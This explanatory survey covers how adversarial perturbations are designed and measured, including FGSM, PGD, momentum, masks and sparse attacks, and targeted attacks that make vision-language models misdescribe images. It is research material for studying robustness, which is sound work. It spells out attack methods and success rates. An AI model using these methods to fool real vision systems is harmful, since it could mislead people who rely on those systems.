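# How the design of adversarial image perturbations affects attack success rates

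## What an adversarial image is and how attack success is measured

An adversarial image is an image altered so that a computer vision model misreads it while a person still sees the original content. Often the alteration is too faint to notice. In an example from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier (a network that assigns each image one label from a fixed list) correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. Shifting each pixel value by at most 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 makes the classifier give a wrong label, though the photograph looks the same. Such images threaten systems like self-driving cars, but they also have protective uses. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) mentions CAPTCHAs that are harder for automated agents to solve and photographs that resist facial recognition.

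Researchers write the adversarial image as $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the list of numbers added to the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its $\delta$ has 150,528 entries. Most attacks work under a budget $\epsilon$, usually the largest absolute value any entry may have. Software tends to rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so papers write a limit of 8 steps as 8/255. The largest absolute value in $\delta$ is its $\ell_\infty$ norm, and other norms measure the overall length of $\delta$ or count its nonzero entries. These norms are proxies for how visible the perturbation is, which is much harder to define. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the formal definition of adversarial examples an ill-posed problem for this reason.

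Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that made a network output a wrong label of their choosing, and they found one for every sample on every network they studied. On a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A classifier was still right 51% of the time under much larger random noise, which had a standard deviation of 1 on pixel values from 0 to 1 and made the digits hardly readable.

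### How an attack finds the perturbation

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a number called the loss, which is small when the model puts high probability on the right label. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The attacker mainly uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and how fast.

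Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest way to use it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\epsilon$ in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change works using a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixel values, even if the budget $\epsilon$ stays the same. With 150,528 values, an average weight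 size of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 47. Random noise has no such effect because it moves values with and against the signs of their weights about equally often, so the changes cancel on average. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen, and FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 did push one network to an 89.4% error rate on handwritten digits.

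One big step relies on the gradient at the original image holding good all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. The attacker takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. The formula, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it, is:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

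The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. Five upward steps would take it to 110, but the projection holds it at 108. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget. An older variant, I-FGSM, starts from the original image and is otherwise much the same.

The momentum iterative method (MIM, also written MI-FGSM) adds a memory of earlier steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total $g$ of past gradients and step in the direction of its sign:

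$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The gradients vary a good deal in size from one step to the next, so the division puts them on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. At $\mu = 0$ the method is plain I-FGSM. At $\mu = 1$ every past gradient counts equally, and Dong and colleagues found this value to be about the best.

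### White-box attacks, transfer and defended models

All three formulas use the gradient, so the attacker must be able to read the model's weights. If the attacker tests the image on that same model, the attack is white-box. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes $\delta$ on a source model and tests the result on a different target model, whose weights may be secret. Many papers call these the surrogate and the victim. In other attacks, the attacker sends many queries to the target and learns from its outputs, but a pure transfer attack doesn't require such queries.

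The word "target" also has a second, unrelated use. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss of the chosen label instead of raising the loss of the correct one. Targeted attacks are usually harder, since on a classifier with 1,000 labels an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels and a targeted attack with only one. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

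White-box strength and transfer can pull apart. Dong and colleagues made untargeted adversarial images on a classifier called Inception v3, with a budget of 16/255, and measured how often each of several models gave a wrong label (in percent):

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 (transfer) | Inception-ResNet v2, defended (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 4.8 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
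| MIM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 7.8 |

Repeating the step makes the attack succeed every time on the source model but less often on other models. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data. In their explanation, the repeated attack climbs to a peak of the loss that is specific to the source model, and momentum carries it past such peaks. They also found that successive MIM steps point in more similar directions than successive I-FGSM steps, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The pattern has held up, though the gain from momentum varies. When Wang and colleagues tested images made on a ResNet-50 against a VGG-16, the single-step attack succeeded 54.6% of the time, I-FGSM 36.5% and MIM 57.9%, so momentum beat the single step by only about 3 points.

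The last column of the table concerns a defended model. One kind of defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part chooses weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under that attack. The other kind of defence filters images before they reach the model. DiffPure, which passes the image through a generative model to remove the perturbation, limited MIM's success rate to 13.3% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

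How robust a defended model looks depends on which network the attack images were made on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. A white-box PGD attack, made on the network itself with a budget of 8/255, cut accuracy to 45.8%. PGD images made on a copy of the network without adversarial training left accuracy at 86.0%.

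### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. This definition leaves open which images belong in the denominator.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 450 of those 900. The attack success rate (ASR) over the originally correct images is 450 out of 900, or 50%. If the 100 original mistakes remain and are counted too, the error rate is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. By that second measure, an attack that had no effect would still score 10%.

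Dong and colleagues test only on 1,000 images that all seven of their models label correctly, so the two counts agree. This presumably tilts the sample towards easy images. Wang and colleagues' formula divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of adversarial images, regardless of whether the model labelled the clean images correctly.

The gap between a model's error rate under attack and the share of initially correct images it loses is widest for models that make many mistakes on clean images, and defended models tend to be among them. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under the white-box attack, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 54.2%, but it lost only about 47.5% of the images it had first got right, assuming that none of its original mistakes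 became correct answers. Mistakes on clean images may also explain why, in Wang and colleagues' results, FGSM, I-FGSM and MIM all score close to 40% against an adversarially trained model while their scores on other models differ widely.

### When the model answers in text

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its answers don't come from a fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide what counts as a wrong answer.

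A targeted attack on a VLM typically starts from two images. The attacker perturbs the first so that the model will describe it as if it were the second. To score the attack, researchers have the VLM caption the adversarial image and the second image, and have a language model rate how similar the captions are. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the attack succeeds if the rating is at least 0.3. The choice of threshold affects the result, since a pair of captions rated 0.4 passes but would fail if the threshold were 0.5.

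Keyword matching is a partial remedy. Someone assigns a few keywords to the second image in advance, and the score depends on how many of them appear in the caption. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) reports separate success rates for matching at least one, at least two and all three keywords. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents the measure as a "judgment-free cross-check" on caption ratings, and every attack it tests scores lower as more keywords are required. The measure is not always judgment-free, because in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* GPT-4o decides whether a caption mentions or implies a keyword.

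An untargeted attack on a captioning model succeeds when the caption no longer fits the image. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses CLIP, a network that rates how well an image and a text match, and counts a success when the score falls below a threshold. It averages the success rate over 41 thresholds between 0.20 and 0.40 so that the result does not depend on a single threshold.

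Other tasks define attack success differently. In retrieval, where the model finds the caption for an image or the image for a caption, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) considers only the matches that were correct before the attack and counts those that drop out of the top results. In visual grounding, where the model draws a box around the object that a phrase describes, the same paper counts an attack as successful when the box drawn after it overlaps the earlier box by less than half. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead defines the ASR of an untargeted grounding attack as the drop in accuracy. Applied to the classifier with 900 correct answers, that definition would give 45%, a third figure for the same attack.

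### Measuring how alike two images look

An attack that turned the whole picture grey would fool any classifier and be of no interest, so papers usually report how close the adversarial image stays to the original. Two scores are common. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows $a$ and $b$ at the same place in the two images, and averages over the image:

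$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\bar{a}\bar{b} + c_1)(2 s_{ab} + c_2)}{(\bar{a}^2 + \bar{b}^2 + c_1)(s_a^2 + s_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The bars mark mean brightness, $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ are the variances, $s_{ab}$ is the covariance (how much the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places), and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score runs from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1.

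LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) uses a neural network to compare two images. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, describes the calculation. Both images go through a trained classifier, and the software records the activations (the intermediate outputs) at several layers. It scales each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images' activations, averages it over the picture and adds up the results from all the layers. Lower values mean the images are more alike. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), distances of this kind matched human judgments of similarity much better than SSIM did.

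Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out four years earlier that adversarial images make distance inside a network a doubtful guide to how people see, because two images that look identical to people can land in different classes inside the network. LPIPS is still informative about visible edits such as a change of colour or texture, but neither score can replace asking people whether they can tell the images apart.

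### The design of a perturbation and the search that finds it

The nested formula of Mądry and colleagues first defines a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, then maximises over it. The set is the design. It can include every $\delta$ up to 8/255, or only those that are zero outside one small square. A search procedure such as FGSM, PGD or MIM carries out the maximisation by picking a member of the set. A higher ASR can come from changing the set or the search, but only a gain from changing the set is evidence about the design.

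In the white-box setting, a good search method is unlikely to distort the measured success rate much. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss was nearly the same every time. Perturbations with higher losses could exist, but gradient methods did not find them. So if two designs have different white-box success rates under a thorough PGD attack, the difference is probably due to the designs.

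Transfer is different because the perturbation with the highest loss on the source model may not have a high loss on the target. Every row of Dong and colleagues' table used the same design, and changing only the search raised the transfer rate to Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. The starting point also matters. Shahgir and colleagues trained a network to propose an initial $\delta$ for attacks on VLMs, which an existing attack then refined within the usual budget. Fifty steps from that $\delta$ gave an ASR of 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from a random start.

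The two are not fully separable, though. Dong and colleagues suggest that momentum may help transfer partly because steadier steps produce a $\delta$ with a greater $\ell_2$ length. Under plain I-FGSM, a pixel value that goes up on one step and down on the next ends up near where it began. Momentum tends to keep the value moving towards the limit $\epsilon$, so the momentum attack changes the image more within the same limit.

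## How large the change is and how its size is counted

Two perturbations within the same $\ell_\infty$ budget can differ a good deal in overall length, so how big a perturbation is depends on the norm that measures it. The common norms belong to one family, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines as

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The $\ell_p$ norm of a perturbation is its ordinary straight-line length when $p = 2$ and the sum of the absolute changes when $p = 1$. As $p$ grows, the largest change makes up more of the sum, and in the limit the norm equals the size of that change, which is the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The $\ell_0$ count of nonzero entries isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same. Papers differ on whether $\ell_0$ counts pixels or pixel values, and a colour pixel has three values.

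If an attacker changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255, the perturbation has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.031, an $\ell_2$ norm of 12.2 and an $\ell_1$ norm of about 4,700. The attacker could make an image that looks very different, with the same $\ell_2$ norm, by changing 148 values from 0 to 1 and leaving the other 150,380 alone.

The natural smallest budget for $\ell_\infty$ is 1/255, because ordinary image files store each value in 8 bits and so, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, discard any finer detail. At this budget, each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same.

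### The shape each limit favours

A linear model with four pixel values as input shows how the norm used to limit a perturbation's size affects which shape works best. The model's weights are $(3, -1, 0.5, 0.5)$, and the attacker tries to raise its output, the score. The attacker could use a sign pattern, as FGSM does, or a gradient-shaped perturbation, which changes each value in proportion to its weight. A third option is a single-value perturbation, which changes only the first value because it has the largest weight. The table gives the rise in the score from each perturbation when all three have the same size under a given norm.

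| Shape | Equal largest change ($\ell_\infty = 0.1$) | Equal length ($\ell_2 = 0.2$) | Equal total change ($\ell_1 = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign pattern | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient-shaped | 0.35 | 0.648 | 0.84 |
| Single value | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The sign pattern is the same perturbation in every column, $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. Its length is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.01} = 0.2$, and it raises the score by $0.1 \times (3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50$. The gradient-shaped perturbation of the same length is about $(0.185, -0.062, 0.031, 0.031)$, and it raises the score by 0.648. Its largest entry is nearly twice 0.1, so the attacker has to shrink the perturbation to meet the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which reduces the rise to 0.35. Changing only the first value raises the score by $0.2 \times 3 = 0.60$ when the length is limited to 0.2, and by $0.1 \times 3 = 0.30$ when the largest change is limited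 to 0.1.

So each shape comes first under one of the norms, and the sign pattern goes from first to last when the yardstick changes. The general rule for linear models uses the dual norm $\ell_q$, which *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) defines by $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The largest possible rise under an $\ell_p$ budget is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon\, \|w\|_q$$

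For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $\|w\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 5. For an $\ell_2$ budget it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, 3.24, and for an $\ell_1$ budget it is the largest absolute weight, 3. The gap between the sign pattern and the gradient-shaped perturbation depends on how unequal the weights are in absolute value, and the two would be identical if all the weights had the same absolute value.

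With an $\ell_0$ limit of one value, it is also best to change the first value, but the limit doesn't restrict how far that value moves. If it can go from 0 to 1, the score rises by 3. $\ell_0$ limits therefore lead to large changes in a few places, as in sparse attacks and patches.

### Spreading the change out in a real network

An attacker targeting an image classifier can choose among thousands of pixel values and seems to lose little by spreading the change across many of them. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) fixed the $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the total change, and added a cap on the change to any single value. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the budget was 20, enough to change 20 values from 0 to 1 or 1,275 values by 4/255 each.

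The experiments covered three attacks on ordinary classifiers, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. In every combination, the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate was 32/255 or lower. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate while its largest change fell by 80%. One attack on a ResNet-50 went from 89.0% with no cap to 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. In the four-value example, a single weight dominates, so spreading the change greatly reduces its effect. In a photograph, many values presumably matter about equally, so the attacker can spread the change over more of them with little loss of effect. The budgets were also large enough for most uncapped attacks to succeed on around 90% of images, and a somewhat weaker perturbation can still flip the label if the original was stronger than it needed to be.

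The search for a perturbation has to take the cap into account from the start. One attack on small photographs succeeded about 92% of the time when it searched within the cap, but 3.8% of the time when Shirian and colleagues clipped the largest entries of a finished perturbation. A researcher who only tried clipping would wrongly conclude that the attack needs large changes to single values.

On a vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap on the perturbation and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the best uncapped attack must be at least as strong as the best capped one, but the search failed to find it. In a similar case on the ResNet-50, taking the best of five runs instead of a single run reduced the capped attack's lead from 4 points to 2. The same reasoning applies to any experiment in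 which ASR falls as the budget grows.

Results were less consistent for defended models. On networks adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the attack from the ResNet-50 example lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This would make sense if training against small changes across the whole image leaves a network more exposed to concentrated ones. Another attack kept its success under a 4/255 cap on the ImageNet version of the same network, but it had succeeded on only 6% of images without the cap.

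### How success grows with the budget on vision-language models

Attackers who want a VLM to describe one image as another usually allow perturbations of up to 8/255 or 16/255, and earlier attacks had limited success at 4/255 and below. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, asked whether the models were robust to such small perturbations or the attacks were weak. Their attacks were white-box, and the perturbations did not have to survive compression.

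In the models they attacked, the part that processes images passes the language model a sequence of tokens, which are lists of numbers that each correspond to a fixed block of the picture. Their attack, TokRA, makes each token of the perturbed image resemble the token at the same position in a second image, $x_{tgt}$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x_{tgt})\right)$$

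Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th token, $N$ is the number of tokens, and the cosine is 1 when two tokens point in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues compared TokRA with two other methods. Output-space PGD raises the probability that the model, when asked about the main object, names the object in the second image. PA-Attack, which they adapted from an untargeted attack, matches the two images' features before the model merges neighbouring patches into tokens.

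An attack meant to make a photograph of a dog pass for a cat succeeds only if the model names a cat as the main object, answers yes when asked if there is a cat, and answers no when asked if there is a dog. The attack also fails if any answer is garbled. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, judge the answers. The table gives TokRA's results, in percent, on 469 pairs of images for Qwen3-VL and the older Qwen2.5-VL.

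| Budget | Qwen3-VL, strict ASR | Qwen3-VL, confirms the cat | Qwen2.5-VL, strict ASR | Qwen2.5-VL, confirms the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7 | 35.0 | 6.8 | 38.8 |
| 4/255 | 38.2 | 80.6 | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| 8/255 | 64.4 | 98.3 | 66.1 | 96.4 |

At 1/255 almost no image passed the strict test, and at 16/255 the rate on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. Most of the increase came between 2/255 and 8/255. Making the new object appear took a smaller budget than making the old one disappear. For 42.4% of the images at 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the new object but failed one of the other questions. A study that only asked whether the new object was there would report more than twice the strict test's success rate at this budget.

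The other methods did much worse. Output-space PGD's success rate stayed at around 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, and PA-Attack never passed the strict test on images. With PA-Attack at 16/255, Qwen3-VL's answers denied that the old object was present in 31% of cases but named the new one in under 1%, so an attack can erase one object without inserting another.

Neither result shows the highest success rate the budget allows, though. The output-space search starts from the clean image, moves in steps of half of 1/255 and stops as soon as the model predicts the desired name. Zhang and colleagues stop it early because further optimisation degrades the model's language. The search may therefore have left much of the larger budgets unused, which would explain why its success stopped growing. PA-Attack took steps of 4/255 at every budget, so at the smaller budgets a single step could cross the whole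 allowed range. TokRA could also have done better at 4/255. Qwen3-VL passes four sets of tokens to the language model, and TokRA normally matches all of them. Matching only the three sets that go to deeper layers raised the strict ASR from 38.2% to 50.1%, while matching only the main set cut it to 12.6%. All these attacks have the same allowed set of perturbations, so the differences come from the search.

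Attacks on video needed even smaller changes. TokRA passed the strict test on 35.9% of 128 pairs of five-second clips at 1/255 and on 63.3% at 2/255. In one example, the attacker altered a movie scene to make it pass for potato peeling. Qwen3-VL described someone peeling with a knife but still mentioned the woman, the outdoor setting and the watermark from the original film.

It isn't clear why video is easier to attack. The number of frames is not the main reason, because the strict ASR at 2/255 stayed between 55% and 63% whether the model sampled 4 frames or 20. The clips and photographs come from different datasets, which could account for part of the gap. The researchers fed the perturbed frames to the model without re-encoding them, and single-step changes may well not survive ordinary video compression.

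These results support the claim that the apparent robustness at 4/255 came from weak attacks, at least for the Qwen models. On LLaVA-1.5, TokRA did not converge within the allowed 500 steps. The researchers did not check the judge's decisions against human ones.

### Different models at the same budget

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested four VLMs at much larger budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, or about 13, 26 and 51 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. Their attack uses only the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns the image into numbers. It takes 50 steps to bring the encoder's output for the first image close to its output for the second. The researchers paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with others, so an attack might have to turn a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp. An attack succeeded if a language model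 judged that the VLM's one-sentence description fitted the second image. The targeted success rates, averaged over four runs, were (in percent):

| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL | Granite-Vision | FastVLM | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.2 | 41.2 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 20.9 | 47.1 | 27.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 25.0 | 45.9 | 29.5 | 1.6 |

The targeted attack's success depends far more on the model than on the budget. It succeeds over 20 times as often on Granite-Vision as on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget, and quadrupling the budget does not narrow the gap. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust and suggest that its architecture deserves study, but small changes do disturb the model, even though the attack rarely steers it to a chosen description. An untargeted version of the attack succeeded on 93.0% of images against Phi-3.5-Vision at the smallest budget, and on at least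 93% against every other model.

That failure could come from the attack. Vision encoders differ in which layers they expose, so Zini and colleagues had to adapt their code to each model, and the attack may fit Phi-3.5-Vision badly. The results on Qwen2.5-VL make this more plausible. Zini and colleagues reached 9.2% success at a budget of 0.05, while Zhang and colleagues reached 33.0% with less than a third of that budget. The two groups used different sizes of the model, different images and different success tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Zhang and colleagues had a smaller budget and a seemingly harder test, so their higher rate probably comes from a stronger attack.

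The attack success rate rises clearly with the budget only for Qwen2.5-VL. Granite-Vision's drop from 47.1% to 45.9% is smaller than the variation between runs, and it can't mean that larger perturbations are worse, because the larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does. The flat results may come from how the attack updates the image. Zini and colleagues say they use I-FGSM, but their pseudocode moves each pixel value in proportion to its gradient instead of by a fixed step. If the code does the same, many values may never have come near a limit of 0.10 or 0.20 in 50 steps, and raising the limit would change little.

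### Whether norms measure visibility

Zini and colleagues describe a perturbation of 0.05 as hardly visible. Researchers often base such claims on the assumption that a perturbation with a small norm is hard to see. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

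Two images can look alike without having similar pixel values, because a slight rotation or shift changes almost every value but barely alters how the picture looks. Sharif and colleagues give two examples, each 32 by 32 pixels, in which at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, some by 0.87 or more on a scale of 0 to 1. No attack with a normal $\ell_\infty$ budget could produce these images, yet they fool classifiers, and people still recognise them easily.

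To test whether a small norm is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people online to say what was in a series of images. Some saw unaltered images, others saw images perturbed to fool a network, and the rest saw images perturbed by a similar amount to fool both networks and people. The table shows the percentage of labels people got right.

| Size of the perturbation | Unaltered | Made to fool a network | Made to fool networks and people |
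|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| $\ell_2$ of 6 (small photographs) | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| $\ell_\infty$ of 0.1 (small photographs) | 91 | 79 | 36 |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor and turned one digit into another by changing about 4.5% of the pixels. Changes of about the same size under the same norm can seem harmless to people or make them read the wrong digit almost every time.

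The results for photographs are less of a problem for current practice. A limit of 0.1 is about 25 steps, more than three times the common 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people. They also designed the last group of images to be as misleading as possible, which ordinary attacks don't try to do. But their test only detects changes that alter what people think the picture shows. It would miss many visible changes, because someone may see obvious noise all over a photograph of a horse and still call it a horse.

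Replacing the norm with a similarity score such as SSIM doesn't solve the problem. In one of Sharif and colleagues' examples, SSIM is 0.89 between pictures of two different animals but only 0.77 between a picture and a noisy copy of it. A slightly transformed picture of a horse scores just 0.36 against the original.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers $\ell_\infty$ if researchers have to choose a norm. In his example with handwritten digits, a 7 and a 9 have an $\ell_1$ distance of 19.9 and an $\ell_2$ distance of 3.21. Changing all 784 values of the 7 by 0.25, which Goodfellow and colleagues say leaves a digit easy to read, gives distances of 196 and 7. Under both norms, the noisy 7 is therefore further from the original than the 9 is. Under $\ell_\infty$ the order is right, with the noisy 7 at 0.25 and the 9 at 0.996. Goodfellow notes that the example favors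 $\ell_\infty$ and that $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ can work better in other cases. The hand-edited digits of Sharif and colleagues show that $\ell_0$ can also work very badly.

Another objection is that many attackers don't need to hide their changes to an image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and have to get past an automated copyright filter. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. A defence that only resists changes of up to 8/255 is no help against such changes. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that papers on defences had mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern.

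Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, reply that these limits are still useful for research, although they are highly restrictive and don't match real threats very well. A fixed norm and budget define robustness precisely, in a way that researchers can in principle compute, and without a precise definition a claim about a defence may be impossible to refute. Carlini recalls that before the norms became standard, a number of papers never really defined what they meant by a "close" image. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model that fails against norm-limited perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, but that resisting these perturbations may not make a model safe. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for comparing defended models, likewise treats robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

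This is a good defence of using norms to test models, because a VLM that mistakes a dog for a cat after changes of at most 4/255 has failed whether or not the norm models human vision well. The defence is weaker for comparing perturbation designs. A shared norm makes the comparison fair and easy to repeat when both attacks search for perturbations within 8/255. But if one attack adds faint noise everywhere and the other makes large changes to a few pixels, the choice of norm can decide which looks stronger, as it did for the four-value model. Even among perturbations of the same size under one norm, some are easier for people to notice, depending partly on whether their pattern is coarse or fine.

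## How much of the image is changed and where

Attackers usually run FGSM, PGD and MIM in a form that can change every pixel value in the image, but these methods can also leave most of the image unchanged. A sparse attack changes a small number of pixels scattered over the image. An object-focused attack changes only the main subject, such as a bird in a photograph. A patch attack changes one compact region, often with no limit on how much each pixel value changes, and the result can look like a sticker.

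### How a mask restricts the search

In each case the attacker uses a mask $m$, an array of the same shape as the image that holds 1 where the attacker may make changes and 0 elsewhere. If the attacker chooses the mask in advance, PGD needs only one extra multiplication:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\, m \odot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two arrays. The whole image still passes through the model and every value still has a gradient, but the attack changes only the values inside the mask. A momentum attack can use a mask in the same way.

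Patch attacks usually replace pixels instead of adding to them. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, write the adversarial image as

$$x_{adv} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot q$$

where $q$ holds the pixel values of the patch. The perturbation is then $\delta = m \odot (q - x)$, so both formulas can describe the same images. In the second it is natural to let $q$ be any picture at all, with no budget $\epsilon$.

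In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, a smaller region needs larger changes because the output rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights inside the mask. In the earlier example, changing the whole image by 8/255 shifted the output by about 47. A patch of 84 by 84 pixels covers 14% of that image, and with the same budget and average weight it shifts the output by only 6.6. To reach 47, the attacker would need a budget of about 57/255. A patch covering 2% of the image would need 400/255, which is more than the pixel range permits. The attacker can make up some of the difference by placing the patch where the weights are large. A patch also may not need to match the whole-image attack, which at 8/255 often shifts the output more than it needs to.

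### Sparse attacks

*One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) describes the sparsest possible attack, which changes only one pixel. An attacker could in principle try every position for that pixel. There are far too many ways to choose 100 values out of 200,000, so sparse attacks that change more values need another way to decide where the changes go.

Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, search for the mask and the perturbation at the same time:

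$$\max_{s,\,p}\; L(f(x + s \odot p),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \sum_i s_i \le k, \quad 0 \le s_i \le 1$$

Here $p$ is a perturbation of the whole image, $s$ is the mask, and $k$ limits how many values the attack changes. The mask's entries can be fractions, because a gradient method can't work directly with a mask of only zeros and ones. SAIF uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeats these steps:

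1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $p$ and with respect to $s$. The gradient for a mask entry is the image's gradient at that value multiplied by the current entry of $p$, so it is large where switching on the perturbation would have the most effect.
2. Find the $p$ that would be best if the loss were linear. This has every entry at $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
3. Find the best mask under the same assumption, by setting the $k$ most useful entries to 1 and the rest to 0.
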